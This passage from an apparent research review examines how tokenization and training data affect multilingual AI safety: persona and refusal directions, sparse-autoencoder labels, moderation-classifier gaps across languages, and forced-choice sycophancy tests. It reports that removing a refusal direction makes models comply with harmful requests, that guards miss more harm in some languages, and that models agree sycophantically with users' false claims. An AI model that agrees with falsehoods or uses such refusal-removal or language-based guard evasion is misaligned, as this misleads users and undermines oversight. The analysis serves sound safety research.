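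| Predictor | Similarity to English | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Common Crawl | 0.485 (p = 0.002) | 0.758 (p < 0.001) |
| Fertility | −0.429 (p = 0.005) | not significant (p = 0.544) |

Simple dilution predicts the reverse. In the worked example, the magnitude shrinks first and the direction turns as a result, but here fertility predicts only the direction.

### What thirty languages can settle

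The regression shows that fertility, as measured here, can't explain the whole relation with web share. Languages with similar fertility still tend to differ when one has much more web text.

The published coefficients and p-values don't rule out an effect of fertility on magnitude. They imply a fertility coefficient of about −0.1, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.2, so the effect on magnitude could be nearly as large as the one on similarity. For similarity, the two coefficients are about equally large and each is uncertain by about 0.3 either way, so the data can't show which predictor matters more.

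The same figures imply a correlation of about −0.64 between web share and fertility, which widens the intervals by about 30 percent. More languages would narrow the intervals, but two problems would remain. Common Crawl share, like Chiu's Wikipedia counts, is only a rough measure of training text, so the estimated effect of fertility could include part of the effect of scarce data. And if fertility is partly a mediator, controlling for it removes real harm from the estimate.

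Measuring fertility in tokens per character may also have inflated its coefficient. By that measure, Chinese is split about three times as finely as English, although Qwen3 needs about as many tokens for the same content in both. Because the Chinese axis also has an unusually low similarity to English (0.621), this would make fertility look like a better predictor than it is. When the team dropped the four languages without spaces between words and measured fertility in tokens per word, the coefficient of web share for similarity rose from 0.485 to 0.649, but they don't report the fertility coefficient for that version. The questions were translations of one another, so the team could have avoided the problem by using the token premium.

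The results for Chinese and Swahili are evidence against tokenization as the main cause. The Chinese axis has the largest magnitude of all 31 but still points well away from the English one. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona has an extra rule-following component, perhaps connected with politically sensitive topics. Swahili has the lowest similarity, yet it uses Latin letters, and Câmara measured a premium of only 1.42 for it with an OpenAI tokenizer. Qwen3 may split Swahili more finely than that, but probably not as finely as it splits Hindi.

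The differences between axes had a small effect on behaviour. In nine languages, the team steered the model away from the assistant side while prompting it to play an amoral character. Harmful assistance was 2.1 percentage points more common with the language's own axis than with the English one. This is some evidence that the axes differ in more than measurement, but the English axis worked nearly as well.

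Web share and similarity were also correlated in two other models, with a rank correlation of 0.834 in Google's Gemma 2 27B but only 0.482 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Yoo and colleagues did not recompute the axes with one vector per word, such as the vector for its last token. If doing so moved Hindi closer to English, pooling would explain at least part of the distance between them.

### Labelled features in two scripts

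The difference-of-means method requires a researcher to choose a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $f_i$ is a feature's direction, and $a_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. A language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a short label, such as "Olympic athletes". Researchers and auditors rely on these labels because there are too many features to inspect by hand.

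In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne tested the labels of features in Gemma 3 27B, with 16,384 features per layer, on 300 sentences in English, Russian and both scripts of Serbian. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described a topic rather than a script or language. A feature "missed" a version of the sentence if it was inactive on that version.

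| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian 30.1 percent of the time on average, four times as often as reworded English. The selection exaggerates that ratio, because every feature had already responded to the English original. Features missed Serbian about twice as often as Russian, though the selection favours Russian as well. The selection used neither Serbian version, so the comparison between the two scripts avoids this problem. The miss rate at that layer was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin script, with an interval from 1.23 to 1.48.

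Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58 percent of the sentences. In the others, the feature had responded to something in the English and Russian versions that its label didn't mention. These misses still show that the feature behaves differently in Serbian, but they don't contradict the label, because an auditor who relied on it would not have expected the feature to respond.

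Karne read only the activation at the last token, so pooling can't explain the gap between scripts. In most of these sentences the last token is presumably the full stop, which is the same in both scripts. Tokenization could still contribute to the gap through the preceding words, which take about 15 percent more tokens in Cyrillic.

Karne argues that tokenization plays no meaningful role, because the extra tokens in a Cyrillic sentence explained only 3 percent of the variation in how many features it shared with its Latin version. The evidence is weak because the test averaged over all layers, while the gap in miss rates appears mainly in the late ones. The test also can't detect an effect that all Cyrillic sentences have in common. A better argument for Karne's view is that the gap grows with depth. If the model only needed extra layers to assemble Cyrillic words, the gap should be largest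 in early layers and then shrink, but there is almost no gap at layer 16. However, tokenization could also act in the late layers, because they prepare the next token and the possible next tokens differ between the scripts.

Karne attributes the result to training exposure. Serbia's internet domain registry estimated in 2016 that Latin script accounts for about 70 percent of use. Like any comparison of two scripts, the design can't separate the effect of exposure from that of tokenization. Separating them would require models trained on the same Serbian text with different tokenizers.

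The autoencoder's own training text may matter too. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on several languages with others trained only on English. Steering with the multilingual ones gave better translations and summaries in Gemma 2 9B, with smaller gains in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature could therefore fail to activate on Serbian text because the autoencoder was trained on little Serbian, even if the language model represents the concept well.

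### Whether refusal has one direction in all languages

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations made it stop refusing harmful requests in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, repeated the work in 14 languages. They translated the same harmful and harmless English requests into the other 13 and computed each language's direction as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. The directions were nearly parallel. Removing the English, German, Chinese or Thai direction made models comply with harmful requests in almost every other language. The main exception was Yoruba. Models already refused few harmful requests in Yoruba, and the Yoruba direction transferred poorly to other languages.

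Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found almost no cosine similarity between English and Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For literal translations, eleven of the twelve cosines were between −0.15 and 0.14. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.46.

The two studies also differ in their methods. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) applies the first method to three languages with little training text, which helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the languages.

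| | Wang and colleagues | Ivanova | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | chat template, after the request | chat template, after the request | last token of the input |
| Layer | the most effective for removing refusals | 30 | 16 |
| Harmless texts | translations of one set | translations of one set | a different collection for each language |
| Similarity to English | high | high for Belarusian, near 0 for Bashkir and Tajik | near 0, with one exception |

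None of the three averaged over the tokens of a text, so dilution can't explain the disagreement. The choice of token position could still explain part of it. The chat template adds the same tokens after every request to mark the start of the model's answer. At those positions, whatever the language, the model has processed the whole request and is about to respond. Oppong and colleagues do not mention a template. Without one, the last token is part of the request, perhaps a question mark or a fragment of a word, and no token marks the start of the answer.

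The choice of harmless texts is probably a bigger problem. Oppong and colleagues took them from English–Twi parallel text for Twi, and from instruction datasets for the other African languages. The Twi direction therefore includes any difference in style between harmful questions and ordinary sentences, which is unrelated to refusal and may be absent from the English direction. The same flaw may also have inflated the similarity between the directions for literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the harmful prompts (cosines from 0.95 to 0.996), because both calculations subtract the same harmless average.

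Ivanova's results show that these differences in method are only part of the explanation. In Qwen2.5-14B, with parallel requests and template positions, only Belarusian was close to English, while the cosine for Bashkir was about −0.01. Using one fixed layer contributed to the low values, because Bashkir matched English best around layers 35 to 40 and Tajik around layers 20 to 25.

Noise probably contributed as well, because the model barely distinguished harmful from harmless requests in these languages. On a scale where 1 means cleanly separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. When the groups are so close, the difference between their means is small and unrelated variation can determine its direction, as in the worked example. Removing the Bashkir direction did not weaken refusals even in Bashkir, so there is little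 reason to call it a refusal direction.

Adding the English direction, by contrast, more than halved the share of harmful requests that the model complied with in both Bashkir and Tajik. The later layers thus seem to respond to the direction in any of these languages, but harmful requests in Bashkir do little to activate it. A cosine near zero is evidence of this weak activation, but it doesn't show whether the later layers would respond to the direction.

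Faruna (2026) also raised refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa by adding the English direction (*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*). In the smaller models, however, many of these refusals were only statements of uncertainty about the language, and Llama 3 8B also began refusing almost all harmless requests. Faruna reports that the method failed in Arabic, one of the languages in which Wang and colleagues found it effective. The figures should be read with caution because adding several of the gains for Llama 3 8B to the stated starting rates gives refusal rates above 100 percent.

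No one has measured how tokenization affects refusal directions. Oppong and colleagues say it may be a confounder, especially for Amharic, but Hausa is written in Latin letters and its cosines were just as close to zero. Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik are all written in Cyrillic, so bytes per character can't explain why only Belarusian resembled English. Ivanova does not report token counts for the three languages. Belarusian has more language resources than the other two and is closely related to Russian, so either tokenization or training exposure could account for the difference.

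## Moderation classifiers and unequal token counts

A moderation classifier is a model that judges whether a text is harmful. Developers use these classifiers, often called guard models or guardrails, to screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. Most make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Many of the languages they handle badly take a lot of tokens, but these languages also tend to have few labelled examples to train on, so the token count may not be the cause of the mistakes.

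### From text to decision

The classifier computes a vector for each token and reduces these vectors to one score between 0 and 1. Some classifiers average the vectors, while others use only the vector at a single position. Many newer guard models are chat models trained to write "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. The operator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and blocks any text that scores above it.

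A threshold produces two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through. Both depend on how well the classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, and on where the scores lie relative to the threshold (its calibration). These invented scores show the difference:

| | Harmless texts | Harmful texts | Errors at 0.5 |
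|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | none |
| Language A | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 2 false positives |
| Language B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 2 misses |

The AUC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, is 1 in all three languages, so the ranking within each language is perfect. The English threshold still fails in the other two, flagging harmless texts in one and missing harmful texts in the other.

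In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful statements above harmless texts, how often it missed the hateful statements, and how often it flagged the harmless texts. The hateful statements contained no slurs, and the harmless texts resembled hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to reject it. One classifier, based on XLM-R, typically gave harmless texts a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54 percent of the hateful statements in French and 25 percent in Portuguese, and it flagged 42 percent of the harmless texts in French and 58 percent in Portuguese. Its AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, close enough to the 0.5 expected from guessing that no threshold would have made it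 reliable in either language.

Reporting only one error rate can make the worst-served language look like the best. Among the 11 languages, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B flagged the smallest share of harmless texts in Hindi written in Latin letters, at 20 percent, but it missed 77 percent of the hateful ones. In Arabic, PolyGuard, a guard model trained for 17 languages, flagged 69 percent of harmless texts, more than in any other language, and missed 16 percent of hateful ones. It missed at most 6 percent in the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi.

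Some difference between languages will appear by chance. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10 percent and 100 test texts each, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by 9.2 points on average. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that it takes about 200 texts per language to detect that a classifier does 10 points worse in one language, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. All three researchers work for or advise a company that develops moderation software, though they tested only open systems on public data.

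### How extra tokens could cause errors

The most direct route is an input limit. Suppose a text has 350 words and the classifier reads at most 512 tokens.

| | Tokens per word | Tokens in the text | Share never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3 | 455 | 0% |
| Other language | 4 | 1,400 | 63% |

In the other language, the classifier stops after 128 words and misses a threat in the last paragraph. Truncation mostly causes misses, but it can also cause a false positive if it removes the sentence that rejects a quoted insult.

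Some classifiers have much lower limits. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a toxicity classifier for 15 languages that cuts every text to 128 tokens. That is about 98 words in a language that averages 1.3 tokens per word, but only 32 in one that averages 4. Byte-level models also fit less content in some languages than in others. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, pretrained Google's byte-level toxicity model on sequences of at most 512 bytes. Petrov and colleagues measured a byte premium of 3.51 for Burmese, so 512 bytes of Burmese hold as much content as about 146 bytes of English.

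A classifier can instead read a long text in overlapping windows. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on two open guard models, recommends this and flags the whole text if any window seems unsafe. That prevents the misses but adds false positives. If each window has a probability $f$ of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, then for $k$ windows

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

With 512-token windows that advance by 256 tokens, the English text fits in one window and the other text needs five. If $f$ is 5 percent, the false-positive rate is 5 percent in English and 23 percent in the other language. Overlapping windows share much of their text, so the real increase would be smaller. Averaging the window scores avoids the extra false alarms, but a single harmful paragraph may no longer push the text over the threshold.

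Token counts could also matter in short texts. A classifier that averages token vectors may dilute a harmful word if only the word's last fragment carries the meaning, as with the directions in the previous section. If an English slur has its own token, training can link that token's vector directly to harm, but a slur split into five fragments has no single vector for the whole word, and its fragments also occur in harmless words. A misspelling can change the fragments. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites this brittleness as a reason developers have turned to classifiers that process characters or bytes.

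Truncation and windows are unlikely to explain the gaps on benchmarks of short prompts. The prompts in one Bangla test average 24 words, and the longest translation that the HaloGuard developers observed had 553 tokens, well within their limit of 1,200. Both matter more for long posts and documents.

### Guardrail results since 2024

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of guard models across languages in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*. They machine-translated English test sets into eight languages and reported F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The F1 of one guard, Aegis-Defensive, fell from 85 in English to 67 in Bengali and Swahili on one test set, and from 64 to 23 on another.

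The same guard had a high false-positive rate in those two languages. It therefore scored higher outside English (73 against 68) on a test set that contained only unsafe prompts, where a guard that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score.

Later systems still have large accuracy gaps between languages. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a guard that translates every text into English before classifying it. Its accuracy was 97.2 percent in English but averaged 70.4 percent over 132 languages.

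*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares moderation systems on text from Singapore at a threshold of 0.5. The paper's own classifier had an F1 of 88 in Singlish (English mixed with local languages) and 67 in Tamil. OpenAI's moderation system scored 64 in Singlish and 7 in Tamil, while Google's scored 63 and 73. OpenAI's low F1 in Tamil could mean that its system is bad at scoring harmful Tamil texts above harmless ones, or only that it gives most harmful ones a score below 0.5.

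*HaloGuard 1.0* gives both error rates for groups of languages. These are the results for its smaller model:

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Other European | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The report attributes the high false-positive rates to a low share of harmful examples in the training data, 29 percent for the Indic group and 30 percent for the Southeast Asian group. But the share was even lower for the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group (25 percent) and the European group (27 percent), which don't have high false-positive rates. Too few harmful examples should also raise the false-negative rate more than the false-positive rate.

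### How much of the gap is due to tokenization

A tokenization effect fits HaloGuard's results better than the explanation in its report does. The report's overall false-positive rate, 23.9 percent, matches an average over the 17 languages of a public test set that includes only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. The GPT-2 pre-tokenization rule splits words at vowel signs in both languages, and in Serval's measurements the Qwen3 tokenizer had a far higher premium for Hindi than for Chinese or Arabic. But HaloGuard uses the later Qwen3.5, which may split Hindi less, and results from two languages can't rule out other causes, such as poor translations.

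By contrast, Qwen3Guard 8B had an AUC of 0.80 in French and 0.59 in Arabic in Sabadin and colleagues' test, although the two languages have almost equal token premiums with the Qwen3 tokenizer. Over the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the 8B model averaged 0.81 and a much smaller Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65. Most of that difference is presumably due to model size, since both models belong to the same family.

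A more direct test is to change the script of the text that the classifier judges. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) presented the same 2,049 Bangla prompts in Bangla script and in Latin letters. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of Bangla dialects, found that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer uses 1.25 tokens per character in Bangla script and 0.40 in Latin letters. At the average prompt lengths in *BanglaShield*, those rates would give about 186 tokens per prompt in Bangla script and 64 in Latin letters.

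| Guard model | Unsafe prompts missed, Bangla script | Unsafe prompts missed, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 0.4% |

If high token counts were the main cause of misses, writing Bangla in Latin letters should have reduced them. Llama Guard 3 did miss slightly fewer prompts, but it may also have flagged more harmless ones, which miss rates can't show. PolyGuard missed almost twice as many prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script, although a Qwen tokenizer similar to its own also uses far fewer tokens for Bangla in Latin letters. Limited training on romanised Bangla, which has no standard spelling, is a more plausible cause.

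The BanglaShield classifier, which the team trained on both scripts, has almost no gap. Its very low miss rates probably overstate how well it works, because 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are product reviews that the team turned into requests with templates. A classifier trained on similar prompts could learn to recognise the templates.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They translated only the user's request and measured the share of decisions that changed. To allow for noise, they subtracted the share that changed when they altered only the spaces. The average result across nine small guards was 1.5 percent for French, 4.2 percent for Swahili and 4.4 percent for Amharic.

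Swahili and Amharic are in the same resource tier, but Amharic had a much higher token premium when Câmara measured both with an OpenAI tokenizer. The guards use other tokenizers, and the request is only part of their input. Still, their similar results on the two languages suggest that the number of tokens matters less than how well the models handle the language. However, several guards blocked harmless actions more often in Amharic, by up to 5 points, while in Swahili the false-positive rate rose for some guards and fell for others. Script or tokenization could explain this difference.

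Models that read bytes don't provide much clearer evidence of tokenization's effect. In Japanese, Lees and colleagues' larger byte-level model scored 0.896, compared with 0.649 for one token-based model and 0.887 for another, mT5. The byte-level model still did much worse in Indonesian (0.819) than in English (0.977), although both languages use Latin letters. These models also differ in their pretraining. In English, *Charformer* (2021) found that character-level models beat a token-based one on two toxicity datasets, which suggests that tokenization can matter for noisy text.

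No published moderation study appears to have changed only the tokenizer, so there is no sound estimate of how much the tokenizer contributes to the gap between languages. Researchers could get one by training the 14 *TokSuite* models of Altıntaş and colleagues on the same moderation labels.

### Training data, labels and translation

Training data can greatly change a classifier's score even when the tokenizer stays the same. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of one fixed text model. Their final training mixture, mostly Singlish, gave an F1 of 66.5 on a Tamil test, while training on machine-translated Tamil gave 21.2. They suspect that the translator lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context. In another comparison, Singaporean comments gave an average F1 of 80.3 and public English datasets gave 45.3, so knowledge of local speech mattered a great deal.

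A model trained on unbalanced labels can also treat a script as a sign of harm. HaloGuard's training data at first included translations of only the harmful examples, and the classifier then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Adding harmless translations reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Test labels may be wrong or disputed too. Native French speakers labelled 55 percent of Sabadin and colleagues' supposedly harmless French texts as hateful. When a benchmark translates its texts but keeps the English labels, a bad translation counts as a classifier error. What counts as harmful can also depend on culture. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark with policies for African settings, found that PolyGuard and another multilingual guard missed more harm in English than in any other language tested, which neither token counts nor a general lack of training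 text would predict.

### Possible corrections and their costs

Setting a separate threshold for each language corrects poor calibration. In the invented example, thresholds of 0.75 for language A and 0.25 for language B would remove every error. To find these thresholds, an operator needs labelled harmful and harmless texts in each language. Even with 200 harmless texts, a false-positive rate of 5 percent is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. The operator also has to identify a message's language before choosing the threshold, which is difficult when the message mixes several.

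Changing a classifier's threshold can't correct poor ranking. Qwen3Guard 8B has an AUC of 0.54 in romanised Hindi, so changing its threshold would only exchange misses for false positives. When ranking is worse in one language than in another, an operator can usually equalise either the false-positive rates or the miss rates, but not both.

Translating messages into English first lets a classifier use what it learned from English. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that this worked better in 13 of 16 languages. But the translator has its own tokenizer, and it may lose slang or soften a threat. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to failed translations. Compared with Llama Guard 3 8B, which read the original text, their system was more accurate in Hindi (85 percent against 73) but less accurate in French (70 against 87). Translation also adds delay and computation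 to every message.

For long texts, operators could set the limit by content, so that a limit that admits a 350-word English text also admits its translation, even at 1,400 tokens. Processing three times as many tokens takes at least three times as much compute, and the compute for attention, which grows with the square of the length, rises about ninefold. The model must also be able to handle inputs that long. If it can't, the operator can divide the original and the translation at the same paragraph breaks, provided each paragraph fits. Both versions then have the same number of windows, so the translation no longer has extra chances of a false alarm. Operators can't align live messages this way because they have no translation to compare, but they can estimate suitable limits from each language's token premium.

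## Safety scores computed from token probabilities

In some safety tests, the researcher prepares two replies to a prompt, one acceptable and one not, and checks which one the model gives the higher probability. The model writes nothing in this method, called a forced choice, so nobody has to judge whether a reply in Khmer is harmful or only garbled, as they would in an open-ended refusal test. Biderman and colleagues note that the probabilities it requires aren't available for many commercial models, so researchers mostly use it on open models.

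The two replies usually differ in length, and longer texts tend to be less probable because each token adds surprisal. Many researchers therefore divide each reply's total surprisal by its number of tokens and choose the reply with the lower average. This makes the result depend on how the tokenizer splits both replies.

### One pair of replies, two verdicts

Suppose a user says something false. Reply A corrects the user and has a total surprisal of 24 bits. Reply B agrees with the user and has 30 bits, so A is 64 times as probable. The table shows two ways of splitting the same replies into tokens.

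| | Total | Tokens, coarse split | Bits per token | Tokens, fine split | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, corrects the user | 24 bits | 12 | 2.00 | 30 | 0.80 |
| B, agrees | 30 bits | 20 | 1.50 | 36 | 0.83 |

The totals are the same under both splits, but the average favours B under the coarse split, so the test counts the model as agreeing with a falsehood. Under the fine split, the average favours A.

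If $S$ is a reply's total surprisal and $n$ its number of tokens, the average favours A only when

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} > \frac{S_A}{S_B}$$

The right side is 0.8, and the left side is 0.60 with the coarse split and 0.83 with the fine one. Tripling both token counts would change nothing, so a high token premium is harmless here if it is the same for both replies. The premium distorts the result when one reply contains more of the words that the tokenizer splits.

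*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, dismisses the objection that averages depend on the tokenizer, because all the options being ranked share the same model and tokenizer. That reply is fair for a test in one language, but in a comparison of English with Khmer, the ratio of the options' token counts can differ between the languages.

Averaging also favours replies with predictable endings. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B sort texts by topic according to the probability of each topic's name. Totals favoured short names such as "Sports", while averages favoured "Business & Finance" because its last word is almost certain after the first two tokens. The later pieces of a split word are often just as predictable.

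### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it with a forced choice in 38 languages in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics and had them machine-translated. In one prompt, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. One prepared reply agrees, and the other calls the plan tax fraud. Six open models each scored 188,100 items. The sycophancy rate is the share of items in which the agreeing reply had the better average score per token.

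| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 "zero-shot" languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last group consists of Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. The study calls them zero-shot because they are almost absent from the usual data for training models to follow instructions.

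Shah and colleagues identify tokenizer fertility as a structural cause of the increase. They argue that a model forms poor representations of finely split text, so the refusals it learned mostly in English don't activate and the model agrees instead. In Mistral and Qwen, fertility correlates strongly with the sycophancy rate. The gap between the high-resource and zero-shot groups is about the same on harmless and dangerous topics (18.2 and 19.8 points for Qwen). They take this as a sign that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics.

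Shah and colleagues' main argument concerns Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which do about as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Eleven of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian, and Shah and colleagues write that both models have tokenizers built for Indic scripts. In languages such as Khmer and Lao, fertility and sycophancy both rise again, and they call this causal evidence.

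The gap appears in all six models, and two fluent speakers per language reviewed the translations. The tokenizer's role in the gap is much less certain. The objections in the next two parts are inferences from the study's formulas and tables and from other sources, not published findings.

### Counting, guessing and copying

The sycophancy rate is itself computed from token counts, so it could correlate with fertility even if the model's preferences were the same in every language. The direction of any effect depends on the two replies' token counts in each language, which the paper does not report. In its three English examples, the agreeing replies have 22, 18, and 29 words, and the corresponding alternatives have 20, 25, and 30, so neither is consistently longer. The data and models are public, so anyone could rescore the replies by their totals.

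The study also measures fertility as tokens per space-separated word, which means little for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages, because they don't regularly put spaces between words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have the same problem but are in the high-resource group, so the error could either strengthen or weaken the correlation. An easy check would be to repeat the analysis without such languages, as in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*.

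The study's regression may not show that script and language family matter beyond the amount of training data. Adding them explained 42 to 67 percent of the variance left unexplained by the three resource groups. But the study lists 18 scripts and 10 families for only 38 languages, and 13 languages are the only one in their script, so the regression can fit them exactly. If the regression used all the listed categories, labels unrelated to sycophancy would be expected to explain about 66 percent of that variance.

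Guessing is a more serious alternative explanation. Shah and colleagues used a forced choice so they would not mistake poor grammar for agreement, but it produces an answer even when the model understands neither reply. A model that could not tell the replies apart would choose the agreeing one about half the time, and the six zero-shot rates average 48 percent. Guessing would also explain why the gap is the same for diets and for crimes, since a model that doesn't understand the text can't treat dangerous topics differently.

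Guessing alone can't explain rates above 50 percent. Three models average 55 to 57 percent in the zero-shot group, and several exceed 70 percent on dangerous topics in languages like Khmer and Lao. The models may really agree more often in those languages, but the wording of the replies could also raise the rates. In the printed examples, the agreeing reply always begins with "Yes" and repeats more of the user's words. When a prompt mentions "strict authoritarian governments" and "messy democracies", the agreeing reply uses both phrases and the other reply uses neither.

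A model can predict a repeated word without understanding it. Suppose that, in a language the model handles poorly, a new word has a surprisal of 12 bits and a word repeated from the prompt has a surprisal of 2 bits. Two replies have ten words each. The one that agrees with the prompt repeats five words from it, and the other repeats two. The agreeing reply totals 70 bits and the other 100, so the model assigns the agreeing reply a higher probability only because it repeats more words.

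| | Repeated words | New words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing reply | 5 × 2 bits | 5 × 12 bits | 70 bits |
| Other reply | 2 × 2 bits | 8 × 12 bits | 100 bits |

The agreeing reply scores much higher, but the score doesn't reflect a position on the question. In English, the model's training to disagree could outweigh this advantage. Three examples show that this could have happened in the study, but nobody has tested whether it did.

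Researchers routinely check that models score above chance on benchmarks with correct answers. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* examined 185 tasks in nine languages and kept 96, partly by requiring above-chance scores. A sycophancy test has no correct score, but a researcher could add pairs in which one reply is obviously absurd. If a model can't reject the absurd reply in Lao, its sycophancy rate in Lao is weak evidence of how sycophantic it is.

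### The two models aimed at Indian languages

The causal argument requires Sarvam-M to have a tokenizer built for Indic scripts, but Sarvam AI's account contradicts this. The company's *Sarvam-M* says it made the model by further training Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The company tried adding Indian-language tokens to the vocabulary, but the model lost much of its knowledge, and the attempt is listed under "Failed Experiments". The released model therefore presumably uses Mistral Small's tokenizer.

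The company clearly did change the training data, translating about a third of its training prompts into ten Indian languages. Of the translated prompts, 28 percent were in Hindi and 8 percent in each of the other nine languages. If the tokenizer stayed the same, Sarvam-M's low sycophancy in these languages is evidence for the effect of training rather than tokenization.

Odia is one of the ten languages, although the study counts it as zero-shot. On the company's own quality scale from 0 to 9, Mistral Small scored 3.43 in Odia and Sarvam-M scored 7.82. If Sarvam-M is no more sycophantic in Odia than in the low-resource languages, the other four zero-shot languages must average about 66 percent for the zero-shot average to be the reported 56.8 percent.

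Gemma 3 fits the tokenizer explanation better. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* shows that Gemma 3's tokenizer splits Indian languages less finely than those of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.1. But Gemma 3 also differs from those models in its training data. And Llama 3.1 had a lower zero-shot rate than Gemma 3, although the Llama 3 tokenizer splits Khmer far more finely. Token counts therefore don't explain the ranking of the models.

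A better test would compare Sarvam-M with Mistral Small, which was not among the six models. If the two share a tokenizer, every reply has the same number of tokens in both, and any difference in their rates must come from Sarvam-M's further training.

### Sycophancy without averages

Other researchers have found large differences between languages without scoring prepared replies. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, asked three commercial models for their stance on 353 opinions in six languages and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 153 opinions in French, 39 in English and 7 in Portuguese. French and Portuguese need similar numbers of tokens, so tokenization is an unlikely cause. But the prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user, so agreement could reflect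 the model's own stance rather than sycophancy.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, distinguished giving in to an objection from not knowing the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions in six well-resourced languages, then objected to the model's answer without suggesting another. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 64.6 percent of trials, but its first answer had been wrong in nearly two thirds of those trials, so some of the changes may have been corrections. Guessing can also look like sycophancy, because a model that picks at random among four options each time would change its answer 75 percent of the time.

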